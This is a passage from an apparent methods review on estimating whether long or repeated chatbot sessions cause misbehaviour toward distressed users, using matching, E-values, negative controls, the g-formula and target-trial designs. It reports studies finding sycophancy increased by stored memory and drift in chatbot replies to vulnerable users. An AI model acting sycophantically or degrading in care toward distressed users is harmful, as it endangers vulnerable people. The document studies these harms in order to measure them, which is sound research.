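| Anxiety | +2% (not significant) | −20% | +10% (not significant) |

Replika users wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts than every comparison group, but whether they seemed more or less anxious depended on the group. So a study with a single comparison group can reach a conclusion that another reasonable choice of group would have reversed. The matching didn't necessarily fail, because comparing Replika with ChatGPT answers a different question from comparing it with no chatbot.

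### What matching takes for granted

Matching assumes no unmeasured confounding, which means that among people with the same measured characteristics, whether someone has a long session must be unrelated to how the model would have treated them anyway. *Matched Design for Marginal Causal Effect on Restricted Mean Survival Time* (2022) notes, in discussing propensity scores, that adjustment can control only for observed confounding. Someone who downloads Replika the week after a break-up may have spent the previous year writing just like the person he is matched with. The break-up could cause both the download and the lonely posts that follow, and even perfect balance on the previous year's vocabulary would not reveal it.

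The other assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of user in the comparison must have some chance of both a long session and a short one. If everyone in an acute psychotic episode talks for 300 replies, there are no short sessions from such people to compare. A regression will still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating from people who are less ill.

Researchers usually deal with poor overlap by excluding people who have no counterpart. Yuan and colleagues excluded users with extreme scores and dropped any stratum with fewer than five Replika users or five comparison users. In the end, 1,984 of the original 3,451 Replika users remained. Those excluded for lack of a counterpart were by definition unlike the comparison users, so they may well have included the people most drawn to a companion. The results describe the users who remained and would not show an effect confined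 to those excluded.

Shimgekar and colleagues had the same difficulty when they matched posters in forums about paranoia and hearing voices with posters in forums about cooking and engineering. They sorted people into seven strata and dropped one because it held too few people from the cooking and engineering forums. Oddly, they report 1,166 people from the paranoia and voices forums both before and after this step, so readers can't tell how many vulnerable people it removed. Matching increased the difference between the two groups' simulated conversations from about 1.5 standard deviations to slightly more than 2, so removing confounding doesn't always shrink a difference.

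### Four weeks with GPT-4.1

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used standardisation to check whether a chatbot's replies had changed or only its users' messages. In their repeated-use data, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with minimal instructions and memory that carried over between sessions. The resulting 386 transcripts had a median length of 30 messages, with no clear trend over the month, so users' exposure grew through repeated sessions rather than longer ones.

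A Gemini model sorted each user message into one of five categories: distress with an external cause (such as a quarrel), internal distress (such as general hopelessness), a request for help, a significant belief, or none of these. It also sorted each reply into one of seven types, including advice, emotional validation, follow-up questions, and a combined category of boundary-setting, pushback and referral to outside help. Each of two human raters agreed with about 80% of Gemini's labels for follow-up questions, and Gemini found about 80% of the questions they had marked. It found only about a third of the replies they had put in the combined category, so the rates for that category are too low.

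Chu and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate the probability of each type of reply in each user state. This technique infers the preferences that would best explain an agent's choices, then calculates how likely those preferences make each choice. Chu and colleagues do not claim that it reveals the model's hidden aims, although its name suggests that. Overall, their estimates predicted new replies about as well as counting how often each type had followed each state, and did better mainly where examples were scarce.

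When users were in internal distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. For external distress it fell by 6.5 points a week. The probability of boundary-setting, disagreement or referral in response to internal distress rose by 3.7 points a week. Across all conversations, boundary-setting made up 55% of the increase in this category between the first and last weeks, referral 37% and disagreement only 8%. However, the first week had only 21 replies in this category, and disagreement made up 23% of the increase when Chu and colleagues compared earlier with later weeks instead.

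These changes could have come from the users. If people told the chatbot more about hopelessness and less about quarrels as they got to know it, the mix of its replies would change even if it answered each kind of message the same way as before. Chu and colleagues therefore recalculated each week's replies with the five user states held at their week-1 shares. This is the same calculation as in the invented table, with weeks replacing session lengths and user states replacing kinds of user. The mix of states had barely changed, and the share of follow-up questions across all states fell by 6.3 percentage points with the mix held constant, compared with 6.2 without this adjustment.

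Holding the mix of states constant doesn't remove differences within a state, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. A message that mentions feeling low and one that describes a plan to disappear can both count as internal distress. If disclosures became deeper over the month, the chatbot might have had good reason to ask fewer questions and make more referrals. Chu and colleagues measured one such change, a rise from 3.0% to 4.3% in messages classed as not vulnerable but close to it, and argue that it would, if anything, have hidden part of the fall in questions. They couldn't rule out subtler changes in what people disclosed.

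Memory could also explain why the chatbot asked fewer questions. A chatbot that remembers last week's conversation about a user's father doesn't need to ask who he is. The chatbot had memory for every participant, so the study can't separate the effect of memory from that of acquaintance or the users' own habits. Asking fewer questions isn't misbehaviour under most published standards, although Chu and colleagues think questions are the kind of reply most likely to keep a distressed person thinking instead of brooding.

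The figure for internal distress is also less certain than that for external distress. When Chu and colleagues reanalysed the raw counts with a model that gave each person a separate starting level, external distress showed a clear fall of 0.093 a week (p < 0.001). Internal distress fell by 0.056 a week, which could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11). Internal distress was also much rarer in their data.

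The study also compared people at high and low psychological risk, based on questionnaires about depression, anxiety and loneliness. When users described external distress, GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question was 0.27 lower for high-risk users than for low-risk users. On Replika, high-risk users seemed to get more questions about internal distress (0.26 higher), and the chatbot agreed with their beliefs less often (0.13 lower). Character.AI showed no clear difference in its replies to distress.

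Chu and colleagues call all these results exploratory. None of the differences by psychological risk remained significant after their strictest correction for 518 comparisons. Only five differences of any kind did, and all five were between conversation topics, such as emotional support and casual chat. Small numbers of users donated the Replika and Character.AI transcripts, and the paper's tables give different sizes for the GPT-4.1 groups (53 and 57 people in one, 61 and 95 in another). The study also did not match the groups, so high-risk users may have brought different troubles to the chatbot, and GPT-4.1 may respond to those troubles with fewer questions.

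### Why a transcript is a poor guide to vulnerability

Chu and colleagues at least had questionnaires, but a company or researcher with only transcripts has to infer vulnerability from what people write. Small errors in that inference leave a surprising amount of confounding.

Shimgekar and colleagues had two people read 100 posts and judge whether each was delusion-related. The readers' judgement matched the forum the post came from in 80 cases. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of calm users and 80% of distressed users. In the example where length has no effect, standardising by its labels instead of the users' true states lowers the ratio only from 2.17 to 1.76. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the ratio is still 1.23.

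This happens because the label covers a different mix of people in short and long sessions. At 80% accuracy, calm users receive 83% of the replies labelled as going to distressed users in short sessions, where real distress is rare, but only 27% in long ones. Matching on the label therefore compares mostly misclassified calm users in short sessions with mostly distressed users in long ones, although the analyst believes both groups are distressed.

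*Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* (2018) explains that researchers can correct for a classifier's errors if they know how often it makes them. The paper compares the problem to using body mass index in place of obesity. The formula given earlier for wrongly flagged replies works here too. In the example, the classifier assigns 44% of replies in long sessions to distressed users, which the formula corrects to (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 40%. The classifier also assigns them 1.72 of the 2.6 misbehaving replies per 1,000, which the same calculation corrects to (1.72 − 0.20 × 2.6) / 0.60, or 2.0. Dividing 2.0 by 40% gives the correct rate for distressed users, 5 per 1,000.

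The correction needs the right error rates for long and short sessions, and it assumes that the classifier errs equally often whether or not the chatbot misbehaved. If the classifier reads whole transcripts, its error rate will probably vary with session length, because long sessions give it more to read, and with the chatbot's behaviour, because an alarming reply makes the whole conversation look troubled. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, listed errors of this kind among the field's open problems.

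*Proximal Causal Inference With Text Data* (2024) uses two imperfect measures of the hidden characteristic instead of one good one. Roughly, if the two measures err for unrelated reasons, what they have in common reveals the characteristic. An analyst might combine a classifier's output for the user's opening message with a questionnaire about sleep. Two classifiers applied to the same message would be a poor choice, because they would probably make the same mistakes.

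Even a classifier that never misjudged a transcript could mislead the analyst, because the transcript includes the effects of the chatbot's replies. Suppose Ben starts a session calm, gets a bad reply at position 30 and sounds paranoid by position 100. A classifier reads the whole session and marks him as vulnerable, so the analyst matches him with someone who was paranoid from the first message. Part of the harm done by the chatbot now looks like a trait Ben brought with him, and matching on it could hide a real effect of the conversation. The analyst could avoid this mistake by matching on Ben's state before the session.

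The vulnerability ratings that Sharma and colleagues drew from whole Claude conversations carry this risk. The same model also rated the potential for harm from the same transcripts. If a conversation's dramatic tone led the model to exaggerate both ratings, they would rise together even if users' vulnerability had nothing to do with Claude's behaviour. It is reasonable to use such ratings to describe where the potential for harm was concentrated, as Sharma and colleagues did, but matching long and short sessions on them would be much harder to defend.

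Pre-exposure text helps only if the researcher knows when exposure began. Yuan and colleagues dated it from a user's first post or comment in a Replika forum. A user could have talked to the app for months before posting there, and the baseline posts would then already reflect that use.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

After matching, an analyst can calculate how strong any remaining confounder would have to be to produce the result by itself. Two ratios describe its strength. RR_EU is how many times as common the confounder is in long sessions as in short ones, and RR_UD is how many times it multiplies the rate of misbehaviour. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) shows that such a confounder can inflate the observed ratio by at most

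B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

In the example, distress is 8 times as common in long sessions (40% against 5%) and multiplies the rate by 5. The limit, B, is therefore 40/12, or 3.33. The actual distortion was 2.17, well below that limit. It would reach 3.33 only if distressed users received all the replies in long sessions and 12.5% of those in short ones.

Because B is a maximum, it can show that a confounder is too weak to explain a result, but not that the confounder does explain it. In the case where length raises both rates by half, the crude ratio is 3.25. B is larger, at 3.33, so distress could account for the whole ratio. It actually accounts for a factor of 2.17, and the remaining factor of 1.5 is the true effect of length.

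The bound applies to a confidence interval too. In an example from *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, the observed ratio is 2.1, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.1. A confounder with both ratios equal to 2 has a B of 1.33. Dividing the observed ratio and its interval by B gives a ratio of 1.58 and an interval from 1.05 to 2.33, which is still just above 1.

B is always smaller than either of the ratios used to calculate it, so knowing one of them is often enough to rule out a trait as the full explanation. A trait only twice as common in long sessions can't produce a ratio of 2.17, even if it makes misbehaviour a hundred times as likely. For the same reason, the difference in psychosis risk that Buck and Maheux found between frequent users and the rest could account for a ratio of at most about 1.8.

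The E-value condenses the calculation into one number. It is the strength a confounder would need if both its ratios were equal:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the crude ratio of 2.17, this is 2.17 + √(2.17 × 1.17), or 3.76. A hidden trait that is 3.76 times as common in long sessions and multiplies misbehaviour by 3.76 could explain the whole association, but a trait with both ratios below 3.76 could not. In the example, both of distress's ratios exceed 3.76, which is consistent with it explaining the whole association.

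| Observed ratio | E-value |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.43 |
| 1.3 | 1.92 |
| 1.5 | 2.36 |
| 2.0 | 3.41 |
| 2.17 | 3.76 |
| 3.25 | 5.95 |

*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) points out that the E-value is always larger than the observed ratio. This can make a weak result look strong. An E-value of 2.36, for example, is less reassuring than it sounds, because loneliness, insomnia or a determination to extract forbidden answers could each probably be 2.36 times as common in long sessions. However, the two ratios apply after adjustment for the measured characteristics, so a trait that closely tracks something already in the matching counts for less.

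An E-value also describes only one of the many combinations of ratios that could explain a result. *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) notes that it is the special case where both ratios are equal, and there is no reason to expect that of real traits. A trait only 2.5 times as common in long sessions, well below the E-value of 3.76, could still explain a ratio of 2.17 if it made misbehaviour about 10 times as likely. Attempts to get round a model's refusals might be such a trait, since a model has few chances to break a safety rule with people who never ask it to. Reporting the whole range of combinations, and which real traits fall inside it, is more informative.

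The loneliness result from Yuan and colleagues shows how this works with real data. Compared with general Reddit users, Replika users had 63% more posts with signs of loneliness. If we treat this as a ratio of 1.63, the E-value is about 2.6. A recent break-up or bereavement could easily be 2.6 times as common among people who have just taken up a companion app, and could multiply lonely posts by as much. So the matched comparison alone is weak evidence that Replika made people lonelier. (Yuan and colleagues also compared changes over time, which deals with differences between people that stay fixed.)

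*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) describes Sjölander's limits, which use only the observed data and so require no guess about the confounder's strength. For rare events such as misbehaviour, these limits are too wide to help. If half of all replies come from long sessions, and the misbehaviour rates are 1.2 per 1,000 replies in short sessions and 2.6 in long ones, the true ratio could lie anywhere between about 0.003 and 836. Any useful conclusion about hidden selection therefore requires some judgement about how strong it could be.

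### Negative controls

Researchers can also look for hidden selection by repeating the analysis with a different outcome, called a negative control. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), this outcome must be unaffected by the exposure and must share the main outcome's confounders. If the exposure still appears to have an effect, something other than causation must be responsible.

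An error that distress shouldn't affect, such as getting a sum wrong, fails both conditions. A long history might well make a model worse at arithmetic, and if distress has no influence on the error, the comparison can't reveal confounding by distress. Sums can still help test for drift. If wrong answers to equally hard sums became more common late in long sessions, the users' distress couldn't be the explanation, and drift would become more likely. If they didn't become more common, the model might still have drifted in how it handles delusions.

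A negative control for session length should be an error that depends on the user's distress but not on anything that happens in the session. An error in the first reply nearly qualifies, but it may itself keep the user talking. An analyst can avoid this problem by having the model answer each user's opening message again offline and scoring the new answer. The user never saw that answer, so it can't have lengthened the session, and no earlier conversation can have influenced it.

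Suppose the analyst does this in the example where length raises both rates by half, and distressed users make up the same shares of sessions as of replies. Before any matching, the offline answers are 2.17 times as likely to be bad for long sessions as for short ones. Since length can't have caused this, it must come from the kind of user. If matching worked, the ratio would fall to 1, and any excess above 1 would be a sign of selection that the matching had missed. The analyst could also correct for selection by dividing the crude ratio of 3.25 by 2.17, which gives the true effect of 1.5. But this correction assumes that distress distorts both comparisons equally, a stronger assumption than detecting selection requires.

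Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result and how closely the confounders have to agree. Otherwise researchers could too easily explain away a ratio of 1.3 afterwards. Some methods use many controls to estimate how far a study's results typically are from the truth, then adjust its confidence intervals accordingly. The original work on this approach used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another. A chatbot study could score the offline answers for dozens of faults, although faults that often occur together would provide less information than the same number of independent faults.

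A separate article, *Negative controls*, cautions that a control can mislead in both directions. The offline answers might be worse for long sessions because of how sessions entered the archive, for instance if people donated short sessions mainly when nothing had gone wrong at the start. That bias would not be confounding by distress. A ratio near 1 might come from two biases that cancel out, or it might arise because distressed people often begin with something ordinary. If Ben opens with a question about his printer and mentions the neighbours an hour later, the offline answer to his opening message will look as harmless as Ana's.

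## What if the chatbot has already changed the user's state?

Matching on a user's state before a session keeps the chatbot's effects in that session from being mistaken for traits the user already had. But if the user talks to a chatbot every week, earlier sessions may have already changed that state. Ben's distress at the end of week 1 precedes everything he does in week 2, but it may also be a result of what the chatbot told him in week 1.

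*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) gives two conditions that together make ordinary adjustment fail. The first is that a characteristic that changes over time predicts both later exposure and the outcome, which makes it a time-varying confounder. The second is that earlier exposure predicts that characteristic. The paper's main example is the HIV drug AZT. A patient's count of CD4 immune cells predicts both survival and whether a doctor starts the drug, and the drug then affects the count.

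Some evidence points to a similar loop with chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Each half of the loop therefore has support from only one of the two measures. The same loop could affect how long participants in the ChatGPT trial spent using it, because Fang and colleagues did not randomise that time.

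### Two weeks with memory on or off

Suppose 2,000 people use a chatbot for two weeks. In week 1, half of them, chosen at random, have the chatbot's memory on. By the end of that week, 40% of users with memory on are distressed, compared with 20% of those with it off. Users then choose their own setting for week 2. Distressed users choose to have memory on with probability 0.8, and the others with probability 0.4. In week 2, the model misbehaves in 8 of every 1,000 replies to distressed users and 2 of every 1,000 replies to the others, whatever the memory setting. Everyone receives the same number of replies.

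| | Memory on in both weeks | Memory off in both weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who did this | 560 (320 distressed, 240 calm) | 520 (40 distressed, 480 calm) | |
| Misbehaving replies per 1,000 in week 2, crude | 5.43 | 2.46 | 2.21 |
| Distressed users only | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Calm users only | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| If all 2,000 users had done this | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.38 |

The last row shows the true effect. If everyone had memory on in both weeks, 40% would be distressed and the rate would be 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2, or 4.4. If nobody ever had memory, 20% would be distressed and the rate would be 3.2.

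The crude ratio is too high because distressed people tend to keep memory on, so they are overrepresented among users who had it in both weeks. Comparing distressed users only with other distressed users removes this problem, but it also removes the effect of any distress that memory caused, and in this example memory does harm only through that distress. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* calls this a "double bind" and describes it for antidepressants. Depression leads people to take antidepressants, so researchers want to adjust for its severity, but earlier treatment has already changed that severity.

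The adjusted ratio of 1.00 is the correct answer if the question is whether memory makes the model treat a user in a given state worse. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) draws a similar distinction for comparisons between models. In its invented example, two models are equally likely to produce a usable draft of a routine email, but one writes excellent drafts more often, which encourages users to bring it harder emails. That model is also better at the harder emails, producing usable drafts 70% of the time against the other's 30%. Its overall success rate over two rounds is still lower, 81% against 87%, because it receives many more hard requests. An analyst who gave both models the same requests would therefore prefer this model, while one who randomised users and compared success rates would prefer the other.

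Adjusting for distress can mislead even when memory has no effect on the replies, direct or indirect. Robins and colleagues warn that this can happen when a hidden cause affects both the characteristic being adjusted for and the outcome. Suppose 20% of users go through a break-up, which always distresses them, and memory distresses a quarter of the rest. Distress is then 40% with memory and 20% without, as before. But suppose now that the model misbehaves in 8 of every 1,000 replies to people with a break-up and 2 of every 1,000 to everyone else, distressed or not. All distressed users without memory have had a break-up, but only half of those with memory have. The misbehaviour rate among distressed users is therefore 8 per 1,000 replies without memory and 5 with it, so memory falsely appears to protect them.

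### The g-formula

The g-formula, which Robins introduced in the 1980s, calculates the outcome that would follow if everyone had the same exposure history. It is a form of standardisation that lets the mix of users change when the exposure changes it. For memory settings a₁ in week 1 and a₂ in week 2, and distress l between them, the rate is

R(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(l | a₁) × E(Y | a₁, l, a₂)

where the sum runs over distressed and calm, P is the share of users in each state after week 1, and E(Y) is the observed misbehaviour rate for users with that history. With memory on throughout, the formula gives 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. With memory off throughout, it gives 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2. The ratio is 1.38, and the calculation uses only quantities that an analyst could observe.

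The formula doesn't include the probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, which describe which users chose memory in week 2, because it replaces that choice with a fixed setting. It also gives the correct answer in the break-up example, 3.2 with memory (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2) and 3.2 without, as long as break-ups influence the week-2 setting only through distress.

Memory could also affect replies directly. In controlled tests, *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that supplying stored memories made sycophancy 2.38 times as common as with ordinary chat history on one set of questions and 1.55 times as common on another. If having memory on in week 2 raised both misbehaviour rates in the two-week example by half, the g-formula would give 6.6 against 3.2, a ratio of 2.06. Adjusting for distress would give a ratio of 1.5 and miss the harm that occurs through changes in the user's state.

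With more weeks and more characteristics, the analyst needs statistical models. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), on clinical prediction, describes how to use them. One model predicts how the patient's condition changes given the history so far, and another predicts the outcome. The analyst then simulates many histories with the treatment held fixed. In a chatbot study, the analyst would simulate how each user's distress develops from week to week, once with memory always on and once with it always off.

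### Weighting and marginal structural models

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer by modelling who chose memory instead of how distress develops. It weights each user by 1 divided by the probability of the setting they had, given their history. Only one in five distressed users keep memory off, so each one who does counts five times.

| Settings and state after week 1 | Users | Probability of their week-2 setting | Weight | Weighted users |
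|---|---|---|---|---|
| On in both weeks, distressed | 320 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 400 |
| On in both weeks, calm | 240 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 600 |
| Off in both weeks, distressed | 40 | 0.2 | 5 | 200 |
| Off in both weeks, calm | 480 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 800 |

(Including the coin toss in week 1 would double every weight, which would not change the comparison.) Robins and colleagues call the weighted population a pseudopopulation. In it, 40% of the users with memory on throughout are distressed, as are 20% of those with it off. These are the shares that memory itself would produce. A crude comparison of the weighted groups then gives 4.4 against 3.2.

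A marginal structural model describes how the outcome would vary with the exposure history if everyone had that history. For this example it could be

R(a₁, a₂) = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 when memory is on and 0 when it is off. Fitting it to the weighted data gives β₀ = 3.2, β₁ = 1.2 and β₂ = 0. Memory in week 1 adds 1.2 misbehaving replies per 1,000 in week 2, and memory in week 2 adds none. As Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, point out, people often confuse the model with the weighting. The model states which effects the analyst wants, and weighting is one way to estimate them.

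In the unweighted data, among users who had memory in week 1, the rate is 5.43 for those who kept it on and 3.09 for those who switched it off. A company might conclude from this that it could help people by switching memory off after the first week. In this example that would achieve nothing, because the harm has already happened by then, and the rate is low among those who switched memory off because few of them were distressed.

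Weights multiply over time, which can make the estimates unstable. Someone who stayed distressed and kept memory off for ten weeks would have a weight of 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Robins and colleagues recommend stabilised weights, which put the probability of the setting given past settings alone in the numerator:

sw = Π P(aₖ | earlier settings) / P(aₖ | earlier settings, distress so far)

The symbol Π means the product of the fractions for all the weeks. In the two-week example, the weights then range from 0.7 to 2.6 instead of 1.25 to 5, and the estimated ratio stays at 1.38.

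### How the assumptions could fail in chat logs

Like matching, both methods assume no unmeasured confounding, but they need this to hold in every week. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) discuss a version of this assumption, sequential ignorability, for studies of how an AI's messages change people's attitudes. They doubt that it usually holds, because a transcript may not show how a person's beliefs or engagement are changing.

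Classifier errors leave some confounding here too. If a classifier labels 80% of distressed users and 80% of calm users correctly in the two-week example, both methods give a ratio of 1.98 instead of 1.38. At 95% accuracy, the ratio is still 1.60.

The assumption is easier to defend when the exposure is a chatbot's reply rather than a setting the user chooses. Information about the user's life reaches the model only through its input. If the analyst has that whole input, including stored memories and hidden instructions, the remaining variation in the reply comes from the random sampling of its words. But Fresh and Shin raise another difficulty with long histories. Nearly every one is unique, so the analyst has no second conversation with the same history and a different reply.

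Weighting can count rare users more heavily, but the logs must contain at least some users of each kind under every condition being compared. This requirement is called overlap, or positivity. Robins and colleagues say that marginal structural models should not be used to study a factory chemical if workers who are off sick can never be exposed to it. Similarly, if a company automatically switched memory off for every account that showed signs of a crisis, the logs would contain no such users with memory on.

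Consistency requires "memory on" to have a definite meaning. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how commercial chatbots extract details from past conversations and supply them to the model. If a company changes that process in the middle of a study, users with the same setting will have had different exposures, and the estimate will average over versions that nobody outside the company could reproduce.

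The statistical models also have to be right. According to *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories*, errors in the g-formula compound over long simulations, while weighting becomes erratic when few people with a given history choose one of the exposures. An analyst could run both methods, and if the results disagreed, at least one model would be wrong. But agreement would not rule out hidden confounding, because neither method can adjust for anything missing from the logs.

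### A target trial for memory

Some errors come from the design of a study and would remain even if researchers had measured every confounder. To avoid them, epidemiologists write a protocol for the randomised trial they would run if they could, called the target trial, and then imitate each part of it with the data they have. A protocol for comparing memory on with memory off might look like this.

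| Part | Target trial | Imitation in chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults who used the chatbot in each of the last four weeks with memory off | The same, from account records |
| Time zero | The start of an eligible user's first session of the week | The same |
| Strategies | Memory on for two weeks, or off for two weeks | The setting at time zero decides the group |
| Assignment | Random | Assumed random among users with similar earlier use, topics and distress |
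| Outcome | Misbehaving replies in week 2, per 1,000 replies and per user | The same, judged without knowledge of the setting |
| Follow-up | Two weeks from time zero | Two weeks, or until the user changes the setting, with weights to correct for those who do |

The outcome needs both denominators because memory might bring people back more often. Someone who stops using the chatbot has no replies in week 2, so they count as zero in the per-user measure.

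Time zero is the moment when a user qualifies for a study, enters a group and starts being followed. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had an avoidable bias because they set time zero wrongly. One common mistake is to include people who started treatment long before time zero. An early observational study of hormone therapy compared existing users with non-users and found less heart disease among users, but a later randomised trial found more. When researchers reanalysed the observational data by comparing women who had just started the therapy with women who had not, the result resembled the trial's. Women harmed early on had largely dropped out of the group of existing users. Similarly, people who have had chatbot memory on for a year may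 be those who never had a bad enough experience to switch it off.

If memory is on by default, hardly anyone can switch it on. Hernán, Sauer and colleagues (2016), in *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries*, suggest a different target trial, in which existing users either stop or continue. This trial answers a different question, because switching memory off doesn't undo what it has already done to the user. They also explain that when someone qualifies many times, as an account with memory off for 30 weeks would, the analyst can choose one eligible week, or treat every eligible week as the start of a separate small trial and account for the same person appearing repeatedly when calculating the uncertainty.

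People may also switch memory on at an unusual moment, such as during a crisis or a burst of use. *Event-Time Confounding Under Bursty Human Dynamics* (Ai, 2026), a study from the company Scrunch AI, shows how much such timing can matter. People searched the web more in the 30 minutes after certain AI answers than at ordinary moments, but 76% of the excess also appeared around moments selected for comparison, when no answer had arrived. Searches had begun to rise before the answers came. A study of memory should therefore compare people who switched it on with people who left it off but were equally active and distressed that week.

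No published study appears to have applied the g-formula, a marginal structural model or target trial emulation to chatbot logs. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, using three waves of a survey of American adults to imitate a trial of AI use. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *US study finds no link between AI use and depression*, the investigators found no evidence that regular use causes depression but did not rule out harm to particular vulnerable groups. Such a survey can't show what a chatbot wrote, so it can't be used to estimate misbehaviour rates. Companies have the logs that a study of misbehaviour would need. These include changes to memory settings, which donated transcripts generally lack.

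### Sessions grouped by their eventual length

Comparing long sessions with short ones breaks the rule about time zero, because the analyst groups sessions by their length, which nobody knows at the first reply.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 replies, every user wants 200 replies, and a safety system ends the session after the first bad one. If an analyst classes sessions of more than 100 replies as long, the first 100 replies of every long session must be free of misbehaviour, because a bad reply would have ended the session. The rate is then about 4 per 1,000 in long sessions and 24 per 1,000 in short ones, although every reply carried the same risk. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because in medical studies nobody in the group can die during the equivalent period. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which an analysis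 with this flaw made the treatment appear to cut the hazard of death by 44% (hazard ratio 0.56). Correcting the design changed the ratio to 1.12, with an interval that included 1, meaning no effect.

The error can also make long sessions look worse, as in the earlier example where bad replies kept people talking. That example has no immortal time, but the analyst makes the same mistake of letting the outcome help decide which group a session belongs to.

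Hernán (2018), in *How to estimate the effect of treatment duration on survival outcomes*, demonstrates a remedy with 12 imaginary people, for whom aspirin has no effect. Of the four who take none, three die within two years. Of the three who take it for two years, two die, so aspirin seems to reduce the risk. But this comparison leaves out the people who died in the first year while taking aspirin, even though they had followed a two-year plan until they died. Hernán therefore makes a copy of each person for every plan that fits their treatment at the start, and removes a copy once the person departs from its plan. Eight people start aspirin, so eight copies begin the two-year plan. Two die in the first year, and three of the six survivors then stop taking aspirin, so their copies are removed. The three who continue are each counted twice to make up for those removed. This gives six weighted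 deaths out of eight, or 75%, the same as without aspirin.

For chatbots, the plans could be "stop by reply 50" and "continue to reply 200". Each session starts with one copy in each plan. If the safety system ends a session at reply 30 because of a bad reply, the session has followed both plans, so the bad reply counts in both. If the user chooses to leave at reply 30, the copy in the longer plan drops out, and similar users who are still talking get more weight. The weights have to account for the user's distress as it develops, because distress affects who leaves and the chatbot may have caused it.

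Positivity limits which lengths an analyst can compare. In the earlier example, calm users quit with probability 0.10 after each reply, so only about one in 1.4 billion would reach reply 200, and no archive could show how the model treats calm users at that length. About 4% would reach reply 30, so comparing 10 replies with 30 is much more realistic.

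## What does comparing each user with themselves show?

Matching and weighting can only adjust for measured differences between users. Comparing Ben's long sessions with his short ones removes every difference that stays fixed, measured or not, because his genes, upbringing and lifelong suspicion of his neighbours are the same in both.

Suppose the model misbehaves in 2 of every 1,000 replies to Ana and 10 of every 1,000 to Ben, however long the session. Each receives 5,000 replies a year, but Ben gets most of his in long sessions.

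| | Failures in short sessions | Failures in long sessions | Ratio of long-session rate to short-session rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 in 4,000 replies | 2 in 1,000 replies | 1.00 |
| Ben | 10 in 1,000 replies | 40 in 4,000 replies | 1.00 |
| Both together | 18 in 5,000 replies | 42 in 5,000 replies | 2.33 |

Pooling Ana's and Ben's replies makes the failure rate look more than twice as high in long sessions, but each person's own rate is the same in long and short sessions, a ratio of 1. Ben's higher risk raises his rate by the same factor in both, so it cancels when we divide one rate by the other. If his vulnerability also made him more sensitive to session length, his ratio would be higher than Ana's, which is called effect modification.

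Ben's distress on a particular night is not a fixed trait, so it doesn't cancel.

### Early against late replies

The simplest design compares early and late replies within sessions that all reach a given length, such as 100 replies. If 1,000 such sessions contain 60 failures in replies 11 to 30 and 120 in replies 81 to 100, the rates are 3 and 6 per 1,000 replies. The same people received both sets of replies, so a change in the mix of users can't explain the difference. In the earlier example where calm users leave faster than distressed ones, the overall failure rate rises with every exchange but stays flat within the sessions that pass fifty exchanges.

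However, the comparison is affected by everything that changes as a session goes on. By reply 90, Ben may be more tired or upset, or he may have finally brought up what he wanted to say. In *Core Concepts*, a review of designs in which people act as their own controls, Bots, Brown and colleagues (2025) warn that this kind of confounding is especially likely when the periods of interest all come after the comparison periods or all come before them.

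Simulated conversations can have the same defect. Morrin describes psychosis-bench, a test whose scenarios all last 12 turns, so no user can leave early. But the conversations move towards delusional or harmful content, so a model might do worse at turn 12 than at turn 2 just because the message is harder. Morrin also reports that in short tests, talk of a relationship between user and chatbot usually first appears after the second turn and then snowballs. An early stretch of 20 replies could therefore include much of the change an analyst is looking for.

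Looking only at sessions that reach 100 replies can also reintroduce immortal time bias. If a bad reply always makes the user leave within the next 30 replies, these sessions can't have a failure in their first 20 replies, but some will have one in replies 81 to 100. That difference would look like drift. If bad replies keep people talking instead, early failures will be overrepresented, which would make drift look smaller than it is.

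An analyst can check for this by looking at all of a person's sessions, including the short ones. If sessions with an early failure reach reply 100 more or less often than that person's other sessions, the early-late comparison is suspect.

### The case-crossover design

The case-crossover design, which Maclure introduced in 1991, compares what a person was doing just before an event with what the same person was doing at other times. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* describes a well-known application to heart attacks, in which researchers counted people as exposed for an hour after vigorous exercise and unexposed the rest of the time.

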